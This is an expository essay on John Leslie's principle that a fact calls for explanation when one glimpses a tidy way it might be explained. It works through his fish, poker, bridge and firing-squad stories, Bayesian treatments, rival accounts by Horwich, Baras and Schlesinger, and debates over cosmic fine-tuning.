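# Leslie's tidy explanation principle: when a fact calls for explanation

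## What Leslie claimed, and the stories he drew it from

A fact calls for explanation when it would be unreasonable to dismiss it as how things just happen to be. Philosophers use this idea in arguments about God, other universes and the foundations of mathematics and morality, and most other people use it daily without having a name for it. It is hard to say what sets such facts apart, but improbability alone cannot be enough. Ten throws of a fair die can produce 60,466,176 exact sequences, all equally probable, so ten sixes in a row are as likely as 3, 6, 5, 2, 3, 4, 4, 1, 2, 5. Yet only the sixes would make the thrower look for a cause, such as a weight in the face opposite the six.

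In *Universes* (1989), the philosopher John Leslie argued that the sixes call for an explanation because they suggest a neat one, which the jumble does not. Leslie, who taught at the University of Guelph in Ontario, wrote the book to ask whether the universe's fitness for life is evidence of God, of a great many other universes, or of nothing in particular.

In section 1.4, Leslie uses "fine-tuning" to mean only that small changes in the universe's basic features would apparently have made life impossible. If the early universe had expanded slightly faster, for example, matter would have thinned out before any galaxies could form, and if it had expanded slightly more slowly, everything would soon have collapsed again. The term does not imply a tuner. The design hypothesis is the claim that a God or some other purposeful cause made the universe fit for life. Its main competitor is the multiverse,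 a large collection of actual universes with varied properties, which Leslie calls a World Ensemble. A universe in this sense is only part of everything that exists. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, loosely defines one as "a large, causally fairly disconnected spacetime region". An observation selection effect is a limit on what anyone can observe, set either by the instrument or by the conditions observers need to exist. In an example from section 1.1 of *Universes*, there are ninety-seven trillion universes and all but three rule out life, so living beings would only ever see one of those three.

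### The fish, the poker hand and the thumb

In section 1.9, Leslie imagines that you catch a fish 23.2576 inches long in a lake too cloudy to see into. You would tend to think its length needs no explanation, he says, since every fish must have some length. Then you discover that your fishing apparatus can accept only fish of that length, give or take one part in a million. Now the catch seems to need explaining, and Leslie offers three explanations, any of which would do. Perhaps the lake holds millions of fish of different lengths, and the apparatus eventually met one that fitted. Perhaps there was only one fish, and somebody who wanted you to have a fish supper made it the right length. Or perhaps that person stocked the lake with fish of so many lengths that you were sure to have one you could catch. Leslie immediately rejects the idea that the only fish in the lake just happened to be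 the right length. He also rejects the idea that the lake holds many fish that all happen to be that length.

The fish itself has not changed, and its length is no rarer among fish than it was before. What you have learned concerns the apparatus. It ties the length of the fish to the fact that you caught it, and with that tie in place, hypotheses that would have been idle a minute earlier make the catch something to expect. (The story is also a model of how many universes might explain the one we see, which is a further question.)

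The poker story in section 1.10 avoids the objection that the verdict shifts only because the size limit is new evidence, since the player learns nothing new and only remembers something. Your opponent lays down an eight, a six, a five, a four and a three. The hand looks like rubbish, and you naturally put it down to chance. Then you remember that poker has many versions, and that tonight you agreed on one in which this hand, the Little Tiger, beats your own much stronger-looking cards. You also remember that a million dollars are at stake and that card players occasionally cheat. The chance of an honest deal producing those five cards is still 1 in 2,598,960, but now you see a reason why somebody would have wanted them. Leslie offers the story as a reply to people who say that our universe is no more remarkable than any hand of cards, since every hand is equally improbable.

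Leslie takes a third case from the comic writer Ernest Bramah. A silk merchant, Mok Cho, keeps his thumb over a small hole in an embroidered robe while he shows it to customers. The tolerant-minded among them point out that even a magician's thumbs must be somewhere, which is true but doesn't explain why his thumb is over the hole. Its position would mean nothing if the robe were undamaged, but covering a hole suggests a motive, which section 1.29 names as love of money.

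Leslie says in section 1.33 that a good explanation need not involve a hidden agent, though cheats and well-wishers often appear in his stories. Suppose all natural pearls have a speck of grit at the centre. The position of the grit suggests that oysters secrete pearl around whatever irritates them, which is a good explanation even if no oyster plans anything.

### The principle

Leslie concludes in Section 1.11 that a "chief (or the only?)" reason for thinking that something is in special need of explanation is that we glimpse "some tidy way in which it might be explained".

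The bracketed question matters a great deal. If a glimpse of a tidy explanation is a chief reason, then a fact might also need explaining for some other reason. If it is the only reason, then a fact for which nobody can see a tidy explanation needs none, however odd it looks. Leslie does not settle the matter there. When he restates the principle in section 5.29, he keeps "chief" and drops the bracket, which favours the weaker reading. But a passage a page earlier sounds much more like "the only". After considering whether life might stand out through its intricacy or its value, he admits that he is really at ease only when the difference that supposedly cries out for explanation is a difference in how explicable things are.

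Leslie is clearer about what the need for explanation is: justifiable reluctance to dismiss the fact as how things just happen to be. His principle therefore concerns what it is reasonable to believe, not mere curiosity. *Introducing an idea*, the first chapter of Dan Baras's book, which ends by advising everybody to forget about facts that call for explanation, separates several things people mean by the phrase. They may mean that a fact makes them curious or ought to, that nobody has explained it yet, or that looking for an explanation would be worth the effort. A physicist could accept all of that about some feature of the universe and still think it a brute fact. The arguments for God or for many universes need a stronger claim, that we have reason to believe the fact has a special kind of explanation and so to reject any theory on which it has none. Baras reads Leslie as making this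 stronger claim, and Leslie's account of the need in section 1.11 supports that reading.

Why should the need for an explanation depend on whether one is in sight? Leslie's answer in section 5.3 is that there is nothing else to go by: "Things do not bear labels saying whether they are problematic." It would be convenient to settle first whether a fact is special and to look for explanations afterwards, but he thinks the two questions do not come apart so easily. His example is the question why anything exists at all. Many philosophers argue that only one existing thing can explain another, that the question therefore cannot have an answer, and that anyone who finds a puzzle in it is being absurd. He sees much to be said for this way of reasoning. The trouble he finds with it is haste, since people decide too quickly that nothing could explain the fact in question. (He himself thinks that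 an ethical need for a world might conceivably account for the world's existence, a view few share.)

Leslie (1983), in *Observership in Cosmology*, a short paper in the journal *Mind*, argued that the existence of observers needs explaining and criticized philosophers who said otherwise, but he did not state the criterion there. The closest he came was to say that there is actual evidence for a theory when the theory makes logical sense, is simple, and explains "something crying out to be explained" that other theories do not explain simply. In that remark, the need for explanation comes first, and meeting it counts in the theory's favor. The 1989 book adds the reverse inference, from an available explanation to the need for one. The idea may well be older than 1989, though, because Leslie (1988), in *The Prerequisites of Life in Our Universe*, referred readers to several of his previous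 papers for topics he had left out, including why anything ever needs explanation.

### Milk bottles and a stick

Section 5.29 describes a "feedback loop", or a "bootstrapping", between finding an explanation and seeing that something needs one. Leslie observes that we are not born with much idea of what needs explaining. His example is a philosophical baby who watches milk bottles fall off a wall. The baby might well treat it as an ultimate law, with no further explanation, that milk bottles fall at intervals. Then a stick comes into view and approaches each bottle just before it falls. The sight of the stick suggests an explanation and, at the same moment, that there was something to explain.

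This reasoning is not circular, though it can look that way. It would be circular if the bottles needed explaining only because the stick explains them, and the stick were credible only because the bottles need explaining. But the baby believes in the stick because it sees the stick arrive on time, bottle after bottle, and this evidence would be just as good for a baby who had never found falling bottles puzzling. The same observations support both conclusions, so neither has to serve as a premise for the other.

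The milk bottles are an easy case because the stick is in plain view. Nobody at the poker table sees any cheating, so the suspicion has to rest on how well cheating would explain the cards. Leslie uses probability theory to judge this.

### Thirteen spades

Bayes's rule is the theorem that governs how far an observation should shift belief from one hypothesis to another. Leslie presents his principle as one aspect of the point that the rule makes precise: an observation improves your reasons for accepting a hypothesis when the truth of the hypothesis would have made that observation more likely. The rule needs two kinds of number. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the fact in question comes into account. The likelihood is how probable the fact would be if the hypothesis were true. For two competing hypotheses, here cheating and chance, the rule takes a simple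 form:

odds on cheating after the deal = odds before the deal × (likelihood of the hand if the dealer cheats ÷ likelihood of the hand if the deal is honest)

His example is a game of bridge in which Smith deals, Smith receives all thirteen spades, and Smith wins a million dollars. He gives no probabilities, but there are 635,013,559,600 possible bridge hands, so an honest deal has a 1 in 635,013,559,600 chance of giving Smith this one. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that one dealer in a million cheats and that only one cheat in a thousand would deal himself thirteen spades. The hand is then about 635 million times as likely if Smith cheats as if he is honest. Multiplying that by the prior odds of one in a million gives odds of about 635 to 1 that Smith cheated.

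If Smith instead deals himself a nondescript hand, with a few cards in each suit, those exact cards are as improbable as the thirteen spades, assuming the deal is honest. But cheating is no more likely than an honest deal to produce them, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is about one, and the odds on cheating stay near one in a million.

The prior probability of a cheat with a private reason for wanting precisely that dull hand is far too small to matter, because one could imagine such a cheat for each of the 635 billion hands, and before the deal nothing favours this one over the rest. Sections 1.11 and 5.29 do not formally define "tidy", but the word is probably best understood to mean that an explanation makes the fact much more likely than chance does, and is not so contrived that its low prior probability cancels the gain.

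Cheating would remain the more likely explanation even if the invented figures changed considerably. With one dealer in a million still a cheat, the share of cheats who would dare to deal themselves thirteen spades would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 635,000 before cheating and a fair deal became equally likely. Leslie makes the same point without numbers when he says that few card sharpers would dare to deal themselves this hand, but that it is still very suspicious.

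The arithmetic also makes the ten sixes less puzzling. All bridge hands are equally probable if the deal is honest, but not once we allow for cheating. On the figures above, the chance that Smith will deal himself thirteen spades, honestly or not, is about one in a billion, some 636 times the chance of the dull hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmology and Theology* says much the same of a hand with four queens, four kings and four aces, which the possibility of cheating can make considerably more probable than many others. Likewise, ten sixes are as probable as any other run if the die is fair, and much more probable if some dice are loaded.

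So which facts stand out depends on what else a person knows. Section 5.29 gives an example with car number plates. CHT 4271 is one plate among millions, and it would have no special interest on a car you received for your birthday. But suppose Bob, born on the eighth of August, receives a car for his birthday in 1993 with the plate BOB 8893. He would be obtuse to see nothing remarkable in it, although the same plate would be unremarkable on a stranger's car.

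### What tidiness does not establish

In section 5.31, Leslie guards against an obvious misuse of the principle, which is to conclude that a neat explanation must be true. A tidy explanation supports the claim that the fact needs explaining, but it does not show that this explanation is correct, and a competing one may turn out to be tidier still. Leslie imagines a traveller who dozes off on a train and wakes to find everything emerald green. Joke shops sell eyedrops that distort colour vision, and the traveller's companion loves jokes. A prank would be a tidy explanation, but perhaps the military have instead been test-spraying something they call Agent Emerald. The traveller still cannot reasonably say that emerald green is just how everything happens to be around here.

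A story from section 1.30 helps show how a possibly false explanation can be evidence that a true one exists. Bob lives on an island with only two other people, Mike and Jim, and finds his treasure chest empty. The empty chest is equally strong evidence against Mike and Jim, who may have acted together. If Mike turns out to have an alibi, Bob should suspect Jim rather than conclude that the chest emptied itself. A fact can therefore still need an explanation after one candidate is ruled out, as long as others remain. If Jim had a perfect alibi too, Bob would have to reconsider whether there had been a theft at all.

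## Rival accounts of what makes a fact call for explanation

Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician who thought highly of *Universes*, put Leslie's principle more cautiously in his textbook *Metaphysics* (1993), in a passage that *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* quotes. Sometimes nobody knows why a fact holds, but we can think of an explanation that would be very good if it were true. Van Inwagen says it is then wrong to claim that the fact needs explaining no more than a similar fact for which we can think of no such explanation. A fact for which we can think of no explanation might still need one for some other reason, so he accepts Leslie's "chief reason" but not the "only".

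Van Inwagen (1993), in *Leslie, UNIVERSES*, a review of Leslie's book, applies the principle to an easy case. Somebody gets four royal flushes in a row, one in each suit, and a philosopher remarks that any other four hands were just as improbable. It is unreasonable to say that the flushes need no explanation, because they strongly suggest a tidy one and four mediocre hands do not.

How good does the imagined explanation have to be, and how believable? Paul Horwich had already offered something more exact in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). He wanted to know whether a theory earns extra credit for predicting something surprising (he decided that it does not), and along the way he analysed surprise. Let E be the fact, C our beliefs about the circumstances that produced it, and K some other view of those circumstances. P(E | K) means the probability of E if K is true. In Bostrom's summary,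 E is surprising when four conditions hold:

- E was improbable beforehand: P(E) ≈ 0.
- Learning E makes C much less probable: P(C | E) ≪ P(C).
- K would have made E very probable: P(E | K) ≈ 1.
- K was improbable beforehand, but not too improbable.

The limit on how improbable K may be rules out rivals invented to fit the fact, like the cheat with a private reason for wanting one particular dull bridge hand. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, imagines a die that lands 613251436253 and a demon who is especially fond of that sequence and took control of the die. A fair die has a 1 in 2,176,782,336 chance of landing that way, while the demon makes it certain. The rolls favour the demon over chance by a factor of about two billion, a bigger boost than the thirteen spades gave to cheating. But Baras puts the demon's prior probability at 1 in 10^100,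 so the demon is still extremely improbable after the rolls.

The demand that K make E nearly certain is stronger than Leslie needs. In the bridge example, P(E | K) was only one in a thousand, and the thirteen spades were still very suspicious.

### Two accounts in one

Baras noticed that Horwich's conditions contain two separate accounts. On the first, which Baras calls disconfirmation, a fact calls for explanation when it is improbable and undermines what we believed about the circumstances. On the second, which he calls competing hypothesis, a fact calls for explanation when it is improbable and some rival hypothesis would have made it probable. Baras finds the second account in Leslie and van Inwagen. Horwich told him in correspondence that disconfirmation was his official account, and that a rival hypothesis is just one way disconfirmation can come about.

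The two usually go together, since the thought of a loaded die is what normally undermines belief in a fair one. But Baras gives numerical examples of each without the other. Suppose C has a probability of 0.9, K is its only rival, and a fact E with a probability of 0.001 lowers C's probability to 0.5. That is a large drop, but it implies that E's probability given K was only 0.005, so K is hardly a good explanation of E. K became more probable only because E was even less likely given C.

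Now suppose that C starts at 0.999 and K at 0.001, that E has a probability of 0.01, and that K gives E a probability of 0.9. K would explain E very well if it were true, yet C falls only to 0.91. Baras doubts that this drop is significant. The odds on K have risen about a hundredfold, which one could call significant, but C is still ten times as probable. It would be odd to call staying with C unreasonable at those odds, so glimpsing a good explanation can't by itself create the need that Leslie describes.

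Baras objects to the disconfirmation account because he thinks it reverses the order of our reasons. In his view, we doubt that a die is fair because ten fives in a row seem to need an explanation that a fair die cannot give. If the rolls needed explaining only because we already doubted the die, it would be circular to doubt the die because they need explaining. This objection resembles the worry about Leslie's milk bottles, and a similar reply seems available, that the same ten rolls can support both the conclusion that the die is unfair and the conclusion that the rolls need explaining.

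### When no explanation is in sight

George Schlesinger argued in 1991 that a fact can be surprising when nobody sees a tidy explanation for it. In his story, as Bostrom retells it, a tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each. All three houses belong to the same man, who owns no other buildings. No neat explanation comes to mind, and that seems to be part of why the story is so surprising.

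In *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)*, Harker (2012) also argued that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise. Baras uses an oracle to illustrate the point he shares with Schlesinger. The oracle tells you that a die is fair and that its rolls are independent. The die then lands on five ten times in a row. You have ruled out every alternative to chance, but you are at least as astonished as you would have been without the oracle.

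Baras replies that this objection confuses a feeling with a reason. He uses "striking" as a technical word for whatever property gives us reason to think a fact is no coincidence, and people can be surprised without having such a reason. Someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery is amazed, but has no reason to think the win was anything but luck. But after a thousand heads in a row, one more head surprises nobody, though it needs explaining as much as ever. If you know that the die is fair, you should conclude that the ten fives were luck, however strange they feel.

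The same reply works for the tornado. We might check that the story is true, but we do not look for something that steered the storm towards one man's houses. By Leslie's standard the fact needs no explanation, because we are content to call it bad luck.

Baras (2022) presents a harder case for Leslie in *Calling for Explanation*. Each time you shake a container of stones, the large ones rise and the small ones sink. You should believe that this is no coincidence, even if you have no idea what explains it. The distinction between feelings and reasons does not help Leslie here, because you have a good reason for that belief and, apparently, no tidy explanation.

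Leslie could answer that a very vague explanation is enough. Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, supplies the material for this reply when he discusses a coin that alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses. Nobody can say what mechanism would do that, but there might be one, or a person might be manipulating the coin. If C now means that the coin and the tosses are ordinary, and ¬C that they are not, then E makes C less likely than not exactly when

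P(C) ÷ P(¬C) < P(E | ¬C) ÷ P(E | C)

An ordinary coin has about one chance in 10^30 of producing this exact alternating sequence. Even if you were a million to one confident that the coin was ordinary, you should change your mind if the sequence would have even one chance in 10^24 of appearing when something odd was going on. That condition is very easy to meet, because natural constraints often produce simple patterns, people who interfere tend to produce things that mean something to us, and few possible sequences are simple or meaningful in these ways.

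So someone watching the stones does glimpse a rough explanation, that something about shaking sorts them by size. This rescues the "only" reading of Leslie's principle, but it leaves "tidy" meaning very little. The observer glimpses nothing of how the sorting works, and the explanation is credible only because we have seen many mechanisms produce regular results.

### Which rivals count?

Baras's own case against the competing hypothesis account starts with ten rolls of a die that land 3535353535. This sequence seems to call for explanation as much as ten fives do. The rival hypothesis could be that a magician who likes orderly sequences is controlling the die. But another magician might like 1642346124, so every sequence has a rival hypothesis that would explain it. A defender of the account has to say which rivals count, and Baras considers two ways to do so.

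Horwich requires that the prior probability of the rival, K, not be negligible. Baras points out that some natural-looking thresholds make the conditions impossible to meet. P(E) is always at least P(E | K) × P(K), so if E has a probability of 0.001 and K has a prior probability of 0.01, K can give E a probability of at most 0.1, which is not high. Baras accepts that the problem eases if we require only that E be improbable given C.

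His more serious complaint is that the argument now rests entirely on Bayes's rule. Suppose P(K) and P(E) are both 0.01 and P(E | K) is 0.9. Learning E then raises the probability of K from 0.01 to 0.9. This gives us a strong reason to believe that E has an explanation, but only because it gives us a strong reason to believe K, and the idea that E is striking adds nothing.

The other way, which Joshua Schechter suggested in a brief note, is to count only salient rivals. Baras thinks Leslie's "tidy" works similarly and has the same problems. If a salient rival is one that is prominent in our minds, then what needs explaining depends on quirks of psychology. If it is one we ought to consider, we still need to know which rivals those are. Salient hypotheses can also be hopeless. Someone who leaves a tooth under a pillow and finds a dime there in the morning may well think of the tooth fairy.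 The demon would be salient to anyone who had just heard about him, but it is hard to believe that this gives them a reason to think the rolls have an explanation.

Leslie does not have to treat tidiness as salience. Since he ties his principle to Bayes's rule, he can agree with Horwich that prior probabilities matter. Baras's complaint about Bayes's rule is then much weaker against him, because it depends on the assumption that strikingness should give us a reason for belief independent of familiar ones such as simplicity and successful prediction. Leslie does not need such a reason to be suspicious of a card player, though some philosophers may need one. Hartry Field, for example, argues that if mathematical facts are independent of our minds, the match between them and mathematicians' beliefs is too striking to leave unexplained.

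### Facts that could not have been otherwise

Suppose you have never heard of Pythagoras's theorem. You measure hundreds of right-angled triangles and find that the square of the longest side always equals the sum of the squares of the other two. Baras, in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?*, says that this would surely seem to call for explanation, but that nearly every existing account implies it cannot. A theorem could not have been false, so its probability is 1 under the standard axioms. It was therefore never improbable, and no rival hypothesis could make it more probable.

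He takes another example from Marc Lange, who writes about explanation in mathematics. Suppose we choose any row, column or main diagonal on a calculator keypad and type its three digits forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 159951. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. The explanation is short. The digits along any of these lines go up or down in equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 111,111a + 12,210d, and both 111,111 and 12,210 are multiples of 37.

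Baras gives up the assumption that only improbable facts call for explanation. He thinks it fails for ordinary facts as well as mathematical ones. If a trustworthy friend tells you that a coin always lands on the opposite side from last time, you should expect it to alternate, but when it does, that still calls for explanation. So he doesn't think the assumption can be saved by pointing out that real people don't know every logical truth, and that before you did the arithmetic you should have had little confidence that all sixteen keypad numbers were divisible by 37. He does think the alternating coin gives you a reason to stop believing that it is ordinary, whereas it isn't clear that the sixteen numbers give you a reason to abandon any belief.

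Leslie's wording fits these cases better than Horwich's formulas do, because it does not mention probability. Anyone who checks the sixteen numbers can glimpse the possibility that a single reason covers them all, and the algebra confirms that one does. But this explanation does not make the theorem any more probable, so a defender who uses it has to admit that Bayes's rule does not fully capture tidiness.

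### Extraordinary types

Schlesinger also proposed that a fact calls for explanation when it is improbable and belongs to a type of fact that is improbable, whether or not anyone can glimpse an explanation. In *Calling for Explanation: An Extraordinary Account*, an undated paper, Baras defends this idea with the example of a die that lands 12345612345612345612. Any particular jumbled sequence of twenty rolls is just as improbable, but orderly sequences are far rarer than messy ones, so getting an orderly sequence of any kind is improbable too.

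The obvious problem with Schlesinger's account is that every improbable fact belongs to some improbable type, even if it is the type's only member. Schlesinger answered that working scientists recognize the relevant types at once, though they have never tried to define them. Baras adds that we often have to pick a type without a theory of how to do it. For example, a healthy man of 51 who wants to know his chances of living another eleven years must choose a group to compare himself with. Nobody else shares all his characteristics, but insurance companies still estimate such chances well enough. Baras admits that without a rule for choosing types, Schlesinger's account is hard to test, because it is difficult to rule out that some suitable type exists.

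Disorder can also make a type extraordinary. If a thrown stone veers randomly up, down, left and right, its disorder calls for explanation. Schlesinger's account covers this stone, because stones almost never move like that. So does Harker's alternative, on which surprising facts are those that conflict with an expectation. Harker's account also needs a restriction, because we can always "expect" that a particular improbable thing will not happen. Baras suspects that the two accounts, suitably restricted, pick out the same facts.

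In the case of the oracle's die, Schlesinger would say that ten fives are still an extraordinary type of result, so there is still some reason to think they have an explanation, though the oracle's word outweighs it. Leslie would say that no reason remains once every rival is ruled out. Leslie can also say that orderly sequences are a type worth noticing because loaded dice, machines and cheats tend to produce them, while Schlesinger has to rely on intuition here.

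When Baras applies Schlesinger's account to the universe, he finds that it gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another. If the universe could have been any way at all, a universe fit for life is an extraordinary type, but so is a universe with a designer, or a mechanism that keeps producing universes with random initial conditions. Every theory therefore has to start from something extraordinary.

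### Doing without the idea

Bostrom argues that we do not need to talk about surprise at all. Let E be the fact that our universe is fit for life, and let K be the hypothesis that there is a suitable multiverse. If all four of Horwich's conditions hold, E counts as surprising. Now suppose our universe had instead contained only a particular pattern of chaotic light, which would have been just as improbable. If the light would also have undermined the chance hypothesis, and K would have made it probable, then it counts as surprising too, which seems wrong.

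To avoid this result, we have to show that at least one of those two assumptions holds for life and fails for light. We can't just say that life is surprising and light is not, since that is what we are trying to establish. But if we find a good argument, we can put the probabilities directly into Bayes's rule and conclude that E is strong evidence for K, and calling E surprising would add nothing to the argument.

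Baras reaches a similar conclusion from everyday examples. If a monkey at a computer types "My name is Curious George", we suspect someone trained it or is manipulating it. We already know that people like meaningful sentences and sometimes interfere with things, so the sentence is much more likely if someone is interfering than if the monkey is typing at random. Gibberish is not much more likely with interference, so it doesn't make us suspicious. Ordinary probability explains both reactions, so these examples give us no reason to accept a further principle about striking facts. Baras also thinks such a principle could mislead us, because it seems to support conclusions about things we have no experience of, such as the beginnings of universes.

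In his 2022 book, Baras accepts that we can have reason to think a fact is no coincidence. Suppose a magician lets you pick the ace of hearts, shuffles it back into the deck, throws the deck on the ground and keeps one card, which is the ace of hearts. Baras says that of course you should believe he manipulated the cards. But he calls it naive to think that some facts have a special property, strikingness, that lets us infer that they have a special kind of explanation. The publisher's summary of the book describes "calling for explanation" as "a figurative form of speech without a fixed meaning".

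A defender of Leslie can accept much of this, because Leslie never offered his principle as an alternative to probability theory. The principle is a reply to people who say that a suspicious hand of cards needs no explanation because all hands are equally improbable, and those people are wrong even if Baras is right.

Leslie's principle also applies when a new hypothesis occurs to us, as one does to his poker player when he remembers the Little Tiger. Bayes's rule covers only how to revise the probabilities of hypotheses we already have. Baras himself says that the Bayesian framework is a poor model for someone who has not yet thought of a plausible rival but has good reason to expect one. People often start asking about probabilities because they have glimpsed a tidy explanation.

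The drawback of this defence is that the glimpse of a tidy explanation is only a starting point. Whether the fact calls for explanation then depends on the prior probabilities and the likelihoods. Card players can estimate these roughly from their experience of cheats and honest dealers, but anyone who applies the principle to the universe has to find them some other way.

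## Does the universe's fitness for life call for explanation?

Suppose a bullet hits a fly. If the fly was alone on a bare wall, the hit suggests a marksman, or perhaps a machine gun spraying the whole wall. But if the wall was swarming with wasps, beetles and moths, almost any bullet would have hit some insect, and nobody would ask why it hit this one. In chapter 5 of *Universes*, Leslie asks which wall is more like our situation. Even if only one possible universe in a trillion quadrillion could contain life, perhaps equally few could contain fast-rotating neutron stars, or carbon that forms both diamonds and graphite, or particles with a mass of 493.67 MeV (a unit physicists use for very small masses). Nobody thinks such particles are a reason to believe in God or other universes, so why should life be one?

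### Intricacy, value and explicability

Leslie once thought that life's intricacy was a powerful reason to think the universe's fitness for life calls for explanation. The sun would work as before if its individual atoms were moved around a lot, but an ape would die. Biologists cannot do much science without treating this kind of order as something to explain, but they have explained it by natural selection. People who argue from intricacy to God or many universes therefore have to claim that it is still unexplained because natural selection needed suitable physics.

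Leslie came to suspect that this is "double counting". Life's intricacy needs explaining and evolution explains it, so it isn't clear that we can use the same intricacy again to demand an explanation of the physics. He is not sure, because an explanation sometimes needs explaining too. If every rock bore the words MADE BY GOD, and basic physics turned out to produce them, we should certainly ask why the physics was like that.

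Leslie also considers life's value. A universe without consciousness could be neither good nor bad, and Ninian Smart argued that this gives the birth of consciousness a special significance that a wart on somebody's nose lacks. Leslie agrees that the difference matters ethically but doubts that it supports any dramatic conclusion about what exists. We might just say it was good luck that things can matter in our universe.

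Leslie's answer is that life is unusually explicable. God would understandably have preferred a universe with intelligent beings. Alternatively, if there are many universes with varied properties, living beings could only find themselves in the suitable ones. Neither idea explains the 493.67 MeV particles, since we know of no reason God would want them, and observers could presumably exist without them. On this view, value matters after all, but only as part of an explanation in which something acts because of it.

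Leslie gives a scientific version of his fish story. Physicists build a crystal that can glow only if neutrinos of almost exactly 6.75232 eV hit it. When it glows, they should conclude that neutrinos probably come in a range of masses, not that all of them happen to have the one mass the crystal can detect.

This answer makes the need for explanation depend on how good the two explanations are. Leslie accepts that theists have a fairly strong obligation to show that God is a tidy explanation of anything. Landsman (2015) concludes in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* that design and the multiverse both fail as explanations, and that fine-tuning therefore supports neither. If he is right, and nothing else could explain life's existence, Leslie has no reason to treat life differently from diamonds.

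### Fifty sharpshooters

Many people think the question is confused, because nobody could have observed a universe unfit for life. Baron d'Holbach wrote in 1772 that to wonder at the order of nature is to be surprised at one's own existence, and he thought such surprise absurd. Leslie replies that this reasoning would dismiss far too many puzzles. Somebody might propose that the first man and woman appeared when drifting atoms happened to fall into place. We would not be here if our ancestors had not come about somehow, but that does not make the proposal any more believable.

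Leslie's best-known reply is the Firing Squad Story. Fifty sharpshooters fire at you and all of them miss. It is not adequate to respond that you would not be thinking about it if they had hit you. You should conclude that the sharpshooters like you, unless immensely many firing squads are at work and you are one of the rare survivors.

Leslie gives no figures, but if each of fifty sharpshooters trying to hit you misses one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty miss is 1 in 10^50. If they agreed to spare you, that chance is close to 1. Even if the odds on such an agreement were one in a billion beforehand, they are about 10^41 to 1 in favour once all fifty have missed. The result depends heavily on independence, since thick fog could make everyone miss at once, but the fog would also explain the misses.

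Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued that the survivor cannot reason like this. If a net lets through every fish shorter than ten inches, you learn nothing about whether the lake contains short fish from catching only longer ones. Sober thinks the survivor's evidence is uninformative in the same way. Given that he is alive to observe anything, he is certain to observe that he is alive, whether or not the squad meant to kill him. Both likelihoods are 1, so the observation should not change his odds on whether the squad meant to kill him. By the same reasoning, we learn nothing from observing that our universe is fit for life.

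Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing Squads and Fine-Tuning* (2005) that Sober was confused about what counts as background information. The prisoner can take for granted that if he observes anything, he will find himself alive, but not that he will observe something, because that depends on the shooting. Without the second assumption, the probability that he will observe his survival is 1 in 10^50 if the squad is trying to kill him, and close to 1 if it is not. The net case is different because the net would have brought up long fish whether or not there were short ones. Weisberg seems to be right about the squad. A bystander can clearly suspect the sharpshooters, and it would be strange if the prisoner, who knows the same facts, could not.

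Sober has partly changed his view. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, cites a 2019 work in which Sober says that selection effects do not undermine the observation that the laws of physics permit life only within a very narrow range of values. But *Does probability refute evolution?*, a forum summary of Sober's book *The Design Argument*, reports that he still thinks a selection effect defeats the fine-tuning argument. The two reports are compatible if Sober distinguishes observing that the constants are right for life, which we were bound to do, from discovering how few values would have been right.

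Weisberg himself raised a doubt about that discovery in 2010. People knew that life existed long before they knew about fine-tuning. Even if life is evidence of design, he argued, learning that life requires fine-tuning adds nothing unless we assume that a designer would favour a fine-tuned universe, and not just life. Roger White replied in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011) that the assumptions Weisberg granted already make fine-tuning relevant. Darren Bradley argued in *Weisberg on design* (2012) that life supports design, but only given fine-tuning.

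To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all possible values allow life if the laws are lenient, but only one in a million if they are strict, and that both kinds of law are equally probable with or without a designer. Suppose also that a designer produces life half the time under either kind. If we know the laws are lenient, life is no evidence of design. If we don't know which laws we have, life is about twice as likely with a designer as by chance. But life and strict laws together are 500,000 times as likely with a designer as by chance. Weisberg could object that a designer might avoid strict laws. With these numbers, discovering that the laws are strict would still strengthen the case for design unless a designer chose strict laws no more than once in 500,000 times.

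### Straws and incubators

Van Inwagen's *Metaphysics* has a similar story about a lottery. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, and unless it is the shortest, your captors will kill you too quickly for you to notice. You find yourself alive, holding the shortest straw. Drawing it by luck was about as probable as getting twenty heads in a row. Van Inwagen says the only reasonable conclusion is that somebody rigged the draw.

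In *Why Anything?*, Parfit compares two lotteries to show when such a conclusion is reasonable. In one, a thousand people face death and a draw decides which one is saved. If you win, you are very lucky, but there may be nothing to explain, because somebody had to win. In the other, a gaoler will have you shot unless he picks the longest of a thousand straws, and he picks it. Here only one of the thousand results would have saved anybody, so Parfit says he could be almost certain the lottery was rigged. He thinks the Big Bang was like the gaoler's lottery.

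How certain he should be depends on how often gaolers rig lotteries. If one in a hundred would do it to save a prisoner, rigging is about ten times as probable as luck after the draw, but if only one in a million would, luck is still about a thousand times as probable as rigging. With Van Inwagen's much larger bundle, he could overestimate the proportion of such gaolers by more and still be right to think rigging more probable.

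Parfit also answers the complaint that we call life special only because we are alive. He says that life's complexity alone makes it special, since an earthworm's brain is more complicated than a lifeless galaxy. He adds that slightly different initial conditions would also have ruled out stars and heavy elements. This makes life-permitting conditions special regardless of our own importance, but it doesn't remove Leslie's worry about double counting.

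Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson objected to the straw story in 1998. Everybody in the story knew before the draw which straw mattered, but nobody could have specified life as the outcome to watch for before the universe began, so we may have picked it out only after it happened.

Bostrom replies by changing the lottery so that you do not yet exist when it takes place. A machine draws a straw, and an incubator creates you only if that straw is the shortest. When you later learn how you came to exist, you still have reason to suspect a set-up, even though you could not have specified the outcome beforehand.

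Leslie had told a story with the same structure in section 1.16 of *Universes*. A mad scientist freezes a fertilized human ovum and fishes for ten seconds with the apparatus from Leslie's fish story, which accepts only fish of one length. If she catches nothing, she destroys the ovum. A boy born from the experiment should refuse to believe that she used only one ovum and fished only once.

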